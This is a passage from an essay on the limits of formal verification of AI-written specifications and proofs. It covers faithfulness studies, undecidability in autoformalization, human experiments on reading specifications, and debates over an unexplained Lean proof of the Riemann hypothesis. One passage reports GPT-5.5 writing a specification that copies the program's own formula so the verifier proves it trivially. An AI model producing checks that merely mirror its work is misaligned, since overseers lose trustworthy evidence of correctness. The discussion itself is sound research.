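Only 42.3 percent of the accepted specifications passed all three. Some of the rest may be faithful, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ. There is firmer evidence of a defect in about 24 percent, such as a test case that the specification gets wrong. The share that really differs from the reference is therefore probably between 24 and 58 percent. Only about 1.5 percent had a precondition that is never true or a postcondition that is always true. Checks for such complete vacuity are easy to automate, but they would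 have missed nearly all the defects in this sample.

A specification should also reject incorrect programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 903 incorrect C programs submitted to programming contests. They gave three AI models each program and its contest problem, without revealing that the program was wrong, and asked for a specification. Each model succeeded on only about a quarter of the programs, writing a specification that matched the problem and rejected the program.

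A quarter is probably an underestimate. The researchers classified specifications automatically by running up to 40 test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human readers' judgments. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, they could not classify 303 of the 727 specifications that were free of syntax errors. They had also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

The more worrying result is that the verifier approved an incorrect program in 185 of the three models' 2,709 attempts. In 74 of those cases, the specification was too weak to expose the error. In the other 111, it described what the faulty program did instead of what the problem asked for.

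A specification that copies the code can be easier to verify than one that describes the problem. One contest problem asks for the number of cells in a shape at step n. The shape starts as a single cell, and each step adds every cell that shares a side with it, so the counts begin 1, 5, 13. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it wrote a specification requiring the result to equal that formula, and the verifier proved this at once. It would have proved any other formula just as quickly if the program and specification both used it. When GPT-5.5 also saw the problem, it wrote a specification that builds up the count step by step. This is closer to what the problem asks for, but the verifier could not complete the proof. A system that keeps whichever specification the verifier accepts will tend to keep those that repeat the code.

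AI models can score low in this kind of research even when they understand the task. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best model produced acceptable Rocq specifications for only 28 percent of the HumanEval tasks. To count as acceptable, a specification had to come with machine-checked proofs that it allowed the correct output in every test. But the same model found such proofs for only 30 percent of the specifications that experts had written by hand. The low score mostly reflects invalid Rocq code and the difficulty of finding the proofs. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably much better at both writing valid Rocq and finding proofs.

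### Comparing a statement with an intention

There is a general argument that no checker can settle whether a specification expresses what was meant. A checker applies fixed rules to objects with an exact form, and neither an intention nor a request in ordinary English has one, as the "remove duplicates" example showed. Before a checker can compare a specification with an intention, someone has to write the intention down formally. The checker can then compare the two formal statements, but the same question remains about whether the new one expresses the intention.

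The test cases and equivalence proofs in *VerusEval* both depend on its reference specifications, so the researchers had to ask whether those were right. They reviewed 61 suspicious ones and found probable defects in 36. One reference had left out a guarantee, and eleven AI-written specifications had failed the comparison with it. After the researchers restored the guarantee, ten of the eleven were equivalent to the corrected reference.

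The argument seems correct, but checkers can still do a good deal. People who can't state their intention exactly can still be certain about some of its consequences. Nobody who wants the list 3, 1, 2 sorted would accept an empty list, so that one example proves the weak sorting specification unfaithful. No number of examples can prove a specification faithful, but if two people formalize the same request separately and a checker proves their versions equivalent, any remaining error must be one they both made.

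The argument also doesn't show that the human part is difficult, because, like Fetzer's objection to program verification, it applies equally to the easiest cases. Someone has to confirm that a formal version of "3 is odd" means that 3 is odd, but this takes only a few seconds. Lahiri calls the distance between informal requirements and exact program behaviour the "intent gap", and suggests that the effort spent on it should depend on how reliable the software has to be. A few tests that rule out the likely misreadings may be enough for one program, while another needs a full specification.

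### A theorem about translation

Bastounis and colleagues prove a stronger claim about autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language by AI. They show, roughly, that no program can always determine whether a piece of mathematics has a faithful translation.

Their example is a passage that might appear in a textbook. The author takes an equation with a number n and some unknowns, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then defines r as 1/(N + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

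The algebra is trivial, but r may not exist. For example, the equation x + y = n has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. N and r are then undefined, and the author's remark doesn't refer to anything. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a faithful translator should refuse to translate this passage.

Lean would not force a refusal. Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, a made-up value like the one it supplies for the zeta function at 1. A careless translation gives N = 0 and r = 1. The remark becomes (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1, which is true, and Lean accepts it.

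To avoid this, a translator has to know whether N exists, which is difficult because such equations can encode computer programs. For any program, there is an equation with nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, in every case, whether a given program stops on a given input. The question about N is harder still. With a machine that always answered Turing's question correctly, someone could check inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. This search would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one, but it would never end if the program stops on every input. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method always works, even with such a machine. They also obtain harder and harder questions, without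 limit, by making the definition of N more complicated.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The theorem rules out a translator that gives either a faithful translation or a justified refusal for every passage of this kind, but it allows one that sometimes replies that it doesn't know. It also gives no reason to prefer human experts, because a mathematician who faced one of the hard equations would be just as stuck, unless people can solve problems that no program can.

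It seems a translator could also avoid the problem in this example by writing "if there is a smallest n for which the equation has no solution, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". This makes the author's unstated assumption an explicit condition, so nobody has to decide whether it is true. Bastounis and colleagues might object that the author's claim was unconditional. But a reader could see exactly what Lean had and had not proved, which is what most people want from a formal statement.

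Even without this workaround, we can infer little about the usual cases from results about the hardest ones. Despite Turing's theorem, program verifiers can prove that ordinary loops stop, such as the one that adds the numbers from 1 to n. None of the unfaithful statements in Buzzard's post or in the studies of AI-written specifications involved an undecidable question. A clause was missing, a range was wrong, or there were too many definitions for anyone to have read them all. A careful reader with enough time could have found any of these errors.

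The argument from informality still holds against this reply because it doesn't depend on hard cases. Under this argument, a person must judge every statement, whether easy or hard. In practice, the amount of reading limits that person.

An episode at Meta shows how this can go wrong. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote several members of the Lean community on the results. Meta's paper claimed that 56 percent of the target statements in one book had formal versions, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single formal version without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry book, Brian Nugent found that the proved results seemed to be those already in Mathlib. These comments concern individual books, and the others may be better. Other AI models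 did most of the project's checking for faithfulness.

People who knew the subject found the errors quickly once they looked. Bastounis and colleagues fear that finding such errors will become much harder as formal proofs grow, and they cite the length of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But someone who only wants to know whether that theorem is true has to read only its one-line statement, so the proof's length doesn't matter to them. The textbooks are harder to check, even though their code is far shorter, because somebody has to compare the meaning of each theorem and definition with the book.

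## Whether judging a specification takes less expertise than judging the work

Somebody has to compare a specification with what people wanted. That person may still need less skill than a reviewer who reads the whole program or proof, and much of the hope of replacing expert review with checkers depends on this. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. A checker can reliably decide whether a piece of work meets its specification.
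2. The specification is much shorter than the work.
3. A shorter text is easier to judge.
4. So a less skilled person can judge the specification, leave the rest to the checker, and oversee work they could not have reviewed themselves.

Kernels and program verifiers have had bugs, but they are reliable enough for the argument's purposes. The claims that a specification is shorter than the work and easier to judge are more doubtful.

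### How much shorter the specification is

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but Claude's proof of it is 13 million lines long. The gap is smaller for sorting, where the specification needs only two conditions but a fast program may be hundreds of lines long.

Other programs are little more than a list of rules. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small Java program that swaps upper and lower case letters and leaves every other character alone. The program has five branches and a complete specification needs three rules, so someone who can read the specification could probably read the program too. Similarly, if a union contract has 40 rules about overtime, the specification for a payroll system needs all 40. A verifier would still catch mistakes in the code, but reading the specification would take almost as long as reading the code.

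A short statement may rest on long definitions. Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups, for example, depends on 5,600 lines of definitions. Specifications are much shorter than the work in some fields but hardly shorter in others, often including business software.

### Experiments with readers

Much of the research on whether people can judge short specifications uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Its main words are "always" and "eventually", often with time limits.

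Suppose a robot wins a game by reaching a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. A specification might require the robot to stay clear of the opponent throughout the first 30 steps, and to be on the target at some point in the first 35. A robot that first reaches the target at step 33 could meet this specification but would lose the game, even though both requirements sound sensible.

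In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a similar game, capture the flag. Thirteen of them knew formal methods well. Each person saw 30 specifications, each with a map, and chose one of three answers: the specification guarantees a win, it allows a loss, or no plan can satisfy it. On average they got 45 percent right. Half of the specifications in the pool did guarantee a win, so always choosing that answer would have scored about 50 percent.

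The participants usually recognized specifications that guaranteed a win, but they also usually approved those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they had found one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan the specification allowed. In real use, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one because it lets a faulty robot through.

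Shorter specifications were not significantly easier to judge, although even the longest had only 49 symbols. Replacing the symbols with English words didn't significantly help either, though people preferred the English. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from the previous decade that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

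Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder in a follow-up study, *STL*. They gave 55 adults ten specifications each, with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. One group simply answered. The other two first had to draw paths for the robot that obeyed the specification, either three that won or one that lost, and one of these groups also had a program that rejected any path that broke the rules. The three groups scored 62, 66 and 67 percent, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. Without the program, 34 percent of the paths they drew broke the rules.

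One participant in the follow-up had a good method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot couldn't get caught, it could lose only by arriving late. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than experts in logic. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the experiment would be cheap and could change who should read specifications.

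Understanding what a specification states is easier than working out all its consequences. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested the easier task by showing people short formulas, mostly about three coloured lights, and asking what they meant in English. Students who had recently learned the notation got 23 or 24 percent wrong, depending on the class, and researchers who had seen it before got 15 percent wrong. Many students thought that "red until green" allows the green light to stay off forever, but the formula requires it to come on eventually.

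People did worse at turning English into formulas. The students got 47 percent wrong and the researchers 28 percent. Their most common mistake was to leave out "always". For "whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later", someone might write "if red, then eventually blue". In temporal logic, that formula checks whether the red light is on only at the starting moment. If the red light is off then, the formula is true whatever happens afterwards.

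Reading a formula is therefore easier than writing one, which partly supports the substitution argument. But at an error rate of 15 percent per formula, a researcher who read ten such formulas would understand all ten only about 20 percent of the time, if the errors were independent.

Notations other than temporal logic are also hard to read. *Mathematical notation in formal specification* (Finney, 1996) describes a small experiment in which students who had already studied the relevant mathematics and notation read specifications "very poorly", and much worse than supporters of formal methods had led people to expect. *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification* (Finney, 1998) reports later experiments with Z, a specification language based on set theory, in which variable names, comments and structure affected how well people understood a specification. This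 is a little worrying because a checker ignores names and comments. It will accept a definition called "sorted" that allows any order, and the name will reassure the reader.

With AI's help, students can produce verified programs they could not have written alone. Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, gave 14 master's students two 30-minute problems in Dafny, one with ChatGPT and one without. The average mark was 17.39 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. When students had to write both the specification and the code with ChatGPT's help, they scored 2.92 points lower on the specification. One student scored 0 alone and 19 with ChatGPT, but had no confidence in the result. Another received a correct solution, didn't recognise it, and kept asking for changes.

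The sample was small, and today's models would do much better than the one these students used. But a better model wouldn't necessarily help a student recognise a correct answer, and the substitution argument depends on people being able to do that.

None of these experiments also had people judge the finished work. The participants who misjudged the robot's specification might have done even worse with its control software, so the results don't refute the claim that a specification is easier to judge than the work. They do count against a stronger claim that the argument also needs, that someone without much training can judge a specification reliably.

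### Examining a specification without relying on reading

People can judge a specification by trying examples as well as by reading it. Suppose a user asks for a program that takes a whole number n and returns its square root as a whole number, r. An AI model writes a specification saying that r is the largest whole number whose square is at most n. When n is 8, r is 2, because 2² is 4 and 3² is 9. But the user wanted the whole number nearest to the square root, which is 3, since the square root of 8 is about 2.83.

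The user could find the mistake by running the specification on examples. They give an input and the answer they expect, and a program reports whether the specification allows that answer. The specification accepts 3 as the answer for 9 and for 10, but rejects it for 8. The user doesn't need to know logic, but they must know the right answers and happen to try a number like 8. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) studies having AI models write the examples, which would help find a number like 8, but someone would still have to confirm the expected answer.

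Computers can't always run a specification directly. For example, "the largest whole number whose square is at most n" refers to infinitely many numbers, which a computer can't check one by one. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs such specifications with a second version that a computer can run. In this example, the second version could require that the answer r satisfy r² ≤ n and (r + 1)² > n, which takes two multiplications to check. A proof in Lean then shows that the two versions agree on every valid input, so what people learn by running the second version on examples also holds for the first.

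Examples show whether a specification accepts right answers, but a specification should also reject wrong ones. To test this, a tool can change a right answer, which is a form of mutation, and check whether the specification rejects the result. Suppose a specification for the square root r of n requires only that r² is at most n. It accepts the right answer for 9, which is 3. If the tool changes the 3 to a 1, the specification accepts that too, so it is too weak.

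Misu and colleagues apply this method to both preconditions and postconditions, building on earlier work by Endres and by Lahiri. An AI-written specification for the program that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters had passed a verifier, but its postcondition was too weak and its precondition too strict. The postcondition allowed "b" to become "Q", and the precondition excluded inputs such as "+", which the program handles correctly. A single overall score would not have shown how to fix them. Only 35.6 percent of the verified specifications in the study did well both at accepting right answers and at rejecting wrong ones. When Misu and colleagues gave three AI coding agents separate scores as feedback, all three wrote good specifications for more tasks, as measured by tests the agents had not seen.

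Mutation starts from correct answers, which Misu and colleagues took from programs already known to be correct. A new project has no such program, so a person has to supply the answers. That person also has to know whether a changed answer is wrong. For example, if two routes between two towns are equally short, replacing one with the other doesn't create an error.

A user can also examine a specification by trying to prove something that should follow from it. For example, the user may expect that a larger n never gives a smaller r. This follows from the AI's original specification but not from the weak one, which allows r to be 2 when n is 4 and 0 when n is 9. A tool that reports such a pair, called a counterexample, gives the user something concrete to think about. Many tools look for the smallest counterexample, but Danas (2016) found in online experiments that minimal counterexamples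 help people in some cases and mislead them in others.

The user has to know which consequences to expect, which usually requires knowing the subject. The proof may also succeed when the specification is wrong. Rounding down and rounding to the nearest number both give an r that never falls as n grows, so this test would not show that the user and the AI disagree.

Comparing two separately written versions of a specification might reveal a mistake in one of them. If one rounds down and the other rounds to the nearest number, a checker can't prove them equivalent, and the user only has to choose between them. Wang and colleagues did something close to this with 3,037 programming problems. They tried to prove that the two versions of each specification agreed, and found errors in 31 problems that had all passed the tests and a review by AI models.

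But people found errors at a higher rate. Experts reviewed 300 of the problems by hand and found mistakes in 21, or 7 percent. In nine of those, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so they agreed but were both wrong. The same AI system wrote both versions, often basing the second on the first, so they were hardly independent. Versions by separate authors should share fewer mistakes, though the authors could still misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

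Translating the specification back into English is probably the most appealing aid for someone who can't read logic. An AI model that hasn't seen the user's request describes what the formal version requires, and the user compares that description with the request. But English can bring back the ambiguity that the formal version had removed. For example, "Returns the square root of n as a whole number" is a fair description of the specification and matches the request, but it doesn't mention rounding.

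In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, the English versions of the specifications produced no significant improvement. Their translation replaced each symbol with words, and a fluent summary that mentions awkward cases might work better. But one that omits them would be worse than the formula, because the user would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

### Asking people about concrete cases

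In the square root example, the user needs someone to ask them, "Should the answer for 8 be 2 or 3?" Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that finds such questions automatically:

1. The user describes what they want, and an AI model writes several candidate specifications, usually about four.
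2. The tool calculates cases on which the candidates disagree and shows them to the user two at a time.
3. The user accepts or rejects each case, or marks it as unsure.
4. The tool drops any candidate that has disagreed with the user twice, and looks for new cases that separate the rest.
5. The process ends when one candidate is left with enough support, or when none is left, in which case the user has to revise the request.

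Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions, which are patterns that specify what text a program accepts, and on rules about who may do what in a computer system. They recruited people online with some programming experience, in three groups of 50. One group chose directly from the list of candidates. The second judged cases with the list visible, and the third judged cases with it hidden.

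| Task | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid dates (every candidate was wrong) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
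| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged cases did better on every task than those who chose from the list, though the differences on the variable-name and server tasks could be due to chance. The improvement was largest where a wrong candidate looked right or where no candidate was right. Thirteen of the people who chose from the list regularly used regular expressions, and none of them got both the "b" task and the date task right. Hiding the candidates made no clear difference, so people apparently gained little from seeing the formulas.

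A third test used the coloured lights from the research on temporal logic. People recruited online, who were not expected to know temporal logic, found the correct formula 56 percent of the time by judging cases. In two earlier studies, people with training got 43 and 44 percent right on the same problems. The comparison favours the novices because the trained people had to write the formulas themselves, and the novices were clearly ahead on only one of the three problems. Still, they did about as well as the trained people without learning the notation.

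Example cases can make a missing "always" easier to spot. A person may not notice that "if red, then eventually blue" applies only to the starting moment. But if the tool shows a sequence in which the red light comes on at the second step and the blue light never does, anyone who understands the request can reject that sequence.

People using PICK still need to know what they want, often in situations they hadn't thought about. For example, one access rule covers a gradebook used by lecturers, students and teaching assistants, and a teaching assistant can also be a student. Whether that person may grade a particular assignment depends on university policy, so a department secretary might answer more reliably than a programmer.

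The results also fall well short of what a hospital or bank would need. Even with PICK, 16 to 42 percent of people got each regular expression or access rule wrong, and the tasks were small. People who care about the outcome would probably take more care than paid volunteers. When they make mistakes, PICK is more likely to leave them with no specification than with a subtly wrong one, so they lose time but at least know that it failed.

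PICK works only for languages in which a computer can calculate where two candidates differ. No method can do this for every pair of ordinary programs. Lahiri helped develop a more modest tool for ordinary code, called TiCoder. It proposes tests, asks the user whether each one reflects what they want, and uses the answers to choose between AI-written programs. The approved tests form a partial specification. The user has to judge only one input and output at a time, but the tests may not cover the case that matters.

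### When one specification serves many programs

Checking a specification can be worth many hours of experts' time if many programs use it. Suppose cryptographers spend 100 hours checking a formal specification of an encryption standard against the standard's text, and 1,000 programs then use it. That works out to six minutes of checking per program. If an accountant and a programmer spend 10 hours on a specification of one shop's refund rules, all 10 hours go toward a single program, and they may have to revise the specification next year if the shop changes its rules.

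Mathematics gains most from reusing specifications. Experts vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof existed, and anyone who proves a related result can use the same definitions. Cryptography could gain almost as much if standards bodies adopted Philipp's proposal for machine-readable standards. The processor model behind Anthropic's 123 verified libraries could also be reused for many other programs.

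Improving a specification language also helps everyone who uses it later, without requiring them to learn any more logic. Greenman and colleagues found that people misunderstood the word "after" in one version of temporal logic, where it means "in the next state". They renamed it "next_state" for their later students, and their results suggest that the new name helped.

Business programs can share part of their specifications too. Every shop wants its software not to crash and not to show one customer's address to another. Experts could write those requirements once, along with definitions of dates, currencies and tax years. But each shop would still have its own refund rules, and only somebody who knows the shop can judge whether the specification gets them right. The methods based on questions about concrete cases seem the most promising way to involve that person.

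Reuse also carries a risk, because a mistake in a shared definition affects everything that depends on it. Someone still has to decide which specification fits the job, too. For example, a program could compute SHA-256, a widely used function that scrambles data, exactly as the standard requires and still be a poor choice by itself for storing passwords. SHA-256 is so fast that an attacker who steals the scrambled versions can try billions of guesses. A person choosing an existing specification needs to know what it is for, though they don't have to read every line of it.

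### Who will write specifications

One common view is that software engineers will increasingly write and judge specifications instead of code. *Specification Engineering*, the report of a research seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, treats this work as central to future software development. The seminar's participants wanted better ways to validate AI-written specifications, since AI models don't guarantee correct output. Carreira and colleagues advise companies that use AI for verification to focus human effort on specifications.

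Roychoudhury and colleagues summarise discussions among researchers and engineers who expect AI to write many of the specifications too, working from documents, existing code and reports of problems. The participants think engineers "need not" become experts in formal methods but will still have to judge specifications, especially when the tests, specification and program conflict. Engineers will also need to know a field such as finance or medicine, because correctness there depends on more than software.

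Wang and colleagues want to automate specification itself, which they regard as the main obstacle to producing formally correct code on a large scale. They trained an AI model that was small by current standards, partly by rewarding it when its specifications gave the right results on examples. The share of problems for which it produced at least one acceptable specification in four attempts rose from 14.3 to 84.3 percent, and it outperformed the leading general models on their benchmark. A specification counted as acceptable if it passed the tests and AI judges approved it; no person had to confirm its meaning.

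This is strong evidence that AI can take over the translation into formal language, a skill that Greenman and colleagues found even researchers often lack. But the problems came from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise on short puzzles. Each problem had a careful description, stated limits on the inputs, and examples with correct answers, so somebody had already made the decisions that a new business program would leave open.

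Prasad and colleagues argue that even a perfect AI model would leave some decisions to people. If a company asks for a rule that recognises North American countries, the model has to decide whether to include the Caribbean. Neither choice is correct in itself, because the answer depends on what the company needs.

The strongest reply is that the model could often find out what the company needs by reading its contracts and seeing which countries its North American office serves. It could then ask a person only when the records conflict. I think this is realistic, and it would leave people only a few well-chosen questions to answer. But someone would have to answer them correctly, and the experiments suggest that people approve too easily, are confident when they are wrong, and overlook unusual cases.

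People may also stay involved because they are responsible for the software. Roychoudhury and colleagues expect human programmers to remain liable for software that AI agents write and test. For a program that calculates drug doses, the programmer would be liable, but only the pharmacist could tell whether the specification was right. Neither could safely approve the specification alone unless the programmer learned some pharmacy or the pharmacist learned to read specifications. It might be easier for them to go through a set of difficult patient cases together and agree on the dose for each.

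## Correctness without understanding

When a referee recommends a paper, the journal's editor learns that its main claim is probably true, that somebody besides the author understands why, and that there is a person to ask if a reader later finds a mistake. A proof checker such as Lean checks only whether the claim is true. It will accept a proof that nobody can explain, and it can't answer questions about the proof.

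On 20 November 2026, a day after Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the result was about as certain as anything in mathematics, but no one could explain it. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading Masullo's paper proof for months, according to Torres, so people could follow its reasoning. But readers reported problems with that proof the same day, and after that nobody could rely on its conclusion.

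### The argument from 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof does little by itself to make mathematicians believe a theorem. They describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though each badly wanted to. Opinion shifted only when a third group produced a proof supporting the American result.

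On this account, mathematicians gain confidence in a proof from what people do with it. The author explains it to a colleague at a blackboard and writes it up if the colleague is interested. Referees read it, then a wider audience. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, which can lead to new proofs of the same theorem. Others generalize it, use it in their own work or apply its method in another field, and each of these gives people another chance to find a mistake.

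The case against program verification then runs as follows:

1. Confidence in a proof comes from people reading, restating, simplifying and using it.
2. Formal verifications are so long and tedious that nobody will ever do this with one.
3. So people can only believe a verification blindly or not believe it at all.

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer giving a 300-line program to an automatic verifier, which returns 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that this message would never appear for a real program. They were wrong, but their guess about proof length was reasonable. Their example has about 67 lines of proof for each line of program, and Claude's proofs about compiled libraries can take about 33 lines for each machine instruction.

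Some of their other objections have held up better. They pointed out that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one can't be formal. They also thought a verification was worth little unless someone had written the specification independently of the program. When GPT-5.5 copied a program's formula into the specification, the program passed verification at once, which shows why independence matters.

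The article provoked angry replies. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program verification, called it a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, a set of letters the journal printed later in 1979, Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem's correctness is not a matter for a general election. That is true, but the article was about how people come to believe theorems, and those beliefs can be wrong. The argument has never fully ended. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) recalls that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the article for a book of 46 classic papers, one of his colleagues complained of "polemical overreach".

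A better reply accepts the first premise but denies that the conclusion follows, because people don't have to read a verification if they have good reason to trust whatever checked it. Lean's users and developers have done to its kernel nearly everything that De Millo and colleagues say mathematicians do to a proof. They have read it, rewritten it in other languages, simplified it, tried to break it and used it on every theorem in Mathlib. The 1979 article mentions a false proof of the four-colour conjecture that stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. The bug behind the false Collatz proof had been in Lean's kernel for some time, but the developers had a fix three days after the proof appeared. So the social process continues, but people now apply it to a checker and a library of definitions.

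AI has also changed the alternative to formal verification. In 1979, the alternative to an unreadable verification was usually a program that its author understood. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people don't fully understand the programs AI agents write, so they need some other assurance that the programs are correct.

### What an unexplained proof is good for

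DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject on 18 November 2026, two days before Alpöge's announcement. They assume for the sake of argument that the specification is perfect and the checker has no bugs, then ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it. In their view, it conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They argue that it gives people no more insight than the trillionth digit of π, because a graduate student can't learn a technique from it to use elsewhere.

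A single bit can still be very useful, though. Mathematicians have a standard estimate of how many primes there are below a large number x. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is less than (√x × ln x)/8π. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, that bound is about 9 × 10⁵⁰ and the number of primes is about 4 × 10⁹⁷, so the estimate is right to roughly 46 digits. Anyone can now rely on this without knowing how Alpöge's proof works. As DeMillo and Lipton remark, theorems beginning with an "if" stay valid whether or not the conjecture is true, but nobody could be sure of the 46 digits until somebody had proved the hypothesis.

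Someone who wants to prove a similar result about other functions needs to know which ideas made the proof work, and Lean's verdict does not show this. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues against the general view that correctness is the ultimate goal of a proof, because that view would make any program that guarantees correctness an ideal mathematician.

People demand less insight from software than from proofs. Chess programs beat grandmasters, but Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that no one can look inside one and say what insight into chess it uses. Most players don't mind, because they want good moves. Mathematicians usually want insight as well as a proof, and until recently they could hardly get a proof without it.

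### Relying on what others know

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen the evidence. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) explains how such a belief can be rational. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B doesn't. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for the claim, then B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B could never understand A's evidence. B's reasons are about A, such as A's years of studying the question. B may also rely on C, who relies on A, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

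Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, based on about 50 person-years of data collection. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Either each author knew the result "vicariously", or only the group as a whole knew it.

Trusting a checker is partly like relying on an expert. A kernel has no reasons for anything, so the chain of reliance can't end there. But a person who runs a reliable kernel has evidence for the theorems it accepts, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. People like Breitner, who can explain why con-leche never accepts a contradiction, can judge whether the kernel is reliable, and the people who vetted Mathlib's definition can judge whether the formal statement is faithful. Those chains end, as Hardwig wants, in people who understand the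 matter.

A layperson usually lacks the training to repeat an expert's work, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a kernel's. Hardwig thinks laypeople may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has something to gain or who may be covering for colleagues. Anthropic's stake in the Riemann proof was a much weaker reason for distrust, because doubters could rerun the check.

In the physics experiment, somebody understood each part of the work. Alpöge's proof is so long that most of it had probably not been read by any human when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true, although even collectively they didn't understand the argument. Hardwig's account seems to allow this. On the traditional view he discusses, a person who knows something must understand the claim and have evidence for it, and number theorists understood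 the hypothesis and had evidence for it.

### Is it an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he will not know that OpenAI's October results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

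Someone who reads about the Riemann proof in a newspaper relies on authority, while someone who downloads Sutherland's files and runs a kernel doesn't have to rely on it for the reasoning. If the kernel rejected a step, this person would have found a problem that no professor could dismiss. Most mathematicians won't run it and will rely on the few dozen people who did. But one doubter with a big computer could expose a false report within a day, which is rarely possible with a referee's report.

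Friedman's description fits the formal statement much better. The person with the big computer may have no idea whether Mathlib's one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis expresses what Riemann meant, and has to ask a number theorist. How much they have to rely on authority depends on the theorem. Almost anyone can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but very few people could judge the definitions behind Axiom's classification of the finite simple groups.

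Kallel and El Louadi compare two cases from 2026. In May, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. The same day, five mathematicians published a version they had verified themselves, and it entered the literature within weeks. In August, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, and four weeks later people were still arguing about whether the formal version of one of them had the intended meaning. The other nine caused no such dispute, so this is only modest evidence that Lean proofs take longer to settle, but it does show that a disagreement about meaning can continue after a formal proof is complete.

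Friedman's standard of knowing only what he has studied would also rule out most of what mathematicians take from refereed journals. Hardwig considers such independence a "romantic ideal" that would leave people with fewer and cruder beliefs. Friedman's stronger point is that doubting a claim can help a person understand it. Someone who tries to imagine a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't, and understands lines and circles better as a result, which doesn't happen when they run a kernel.

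### Accepting the proof before the explanation

Mathematicians mostly accepted Alpöge's proof but wanted an explanation of its ideas, which the Lean certificate did not provide. In the reactions that Torres collected, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but thought that extracting the ideas would take years. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the result before anyone understood it. Terence Tao considered it the least "digested" of three proofs announced that day because it existed only in Lean.

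Angela Collier, an astrophysicist who makes popular videos, posted a parody in which someone demands credit for an AI proof that they don't understand and that nobody can check. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the programmer sunshowers (2026) replied that people can check it, and that formal systems exist to separate a result's validity from anyone's understanding of it. That answers the objection about checking. The parody's criticism about credit is unfair to Alpöge, who spent months guiding Claude with expert knowledge. It fits OpenAI's October manuscripts better, since Friedman notes that they name only "OpenAI" as their author.

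### Making authors answer for their work

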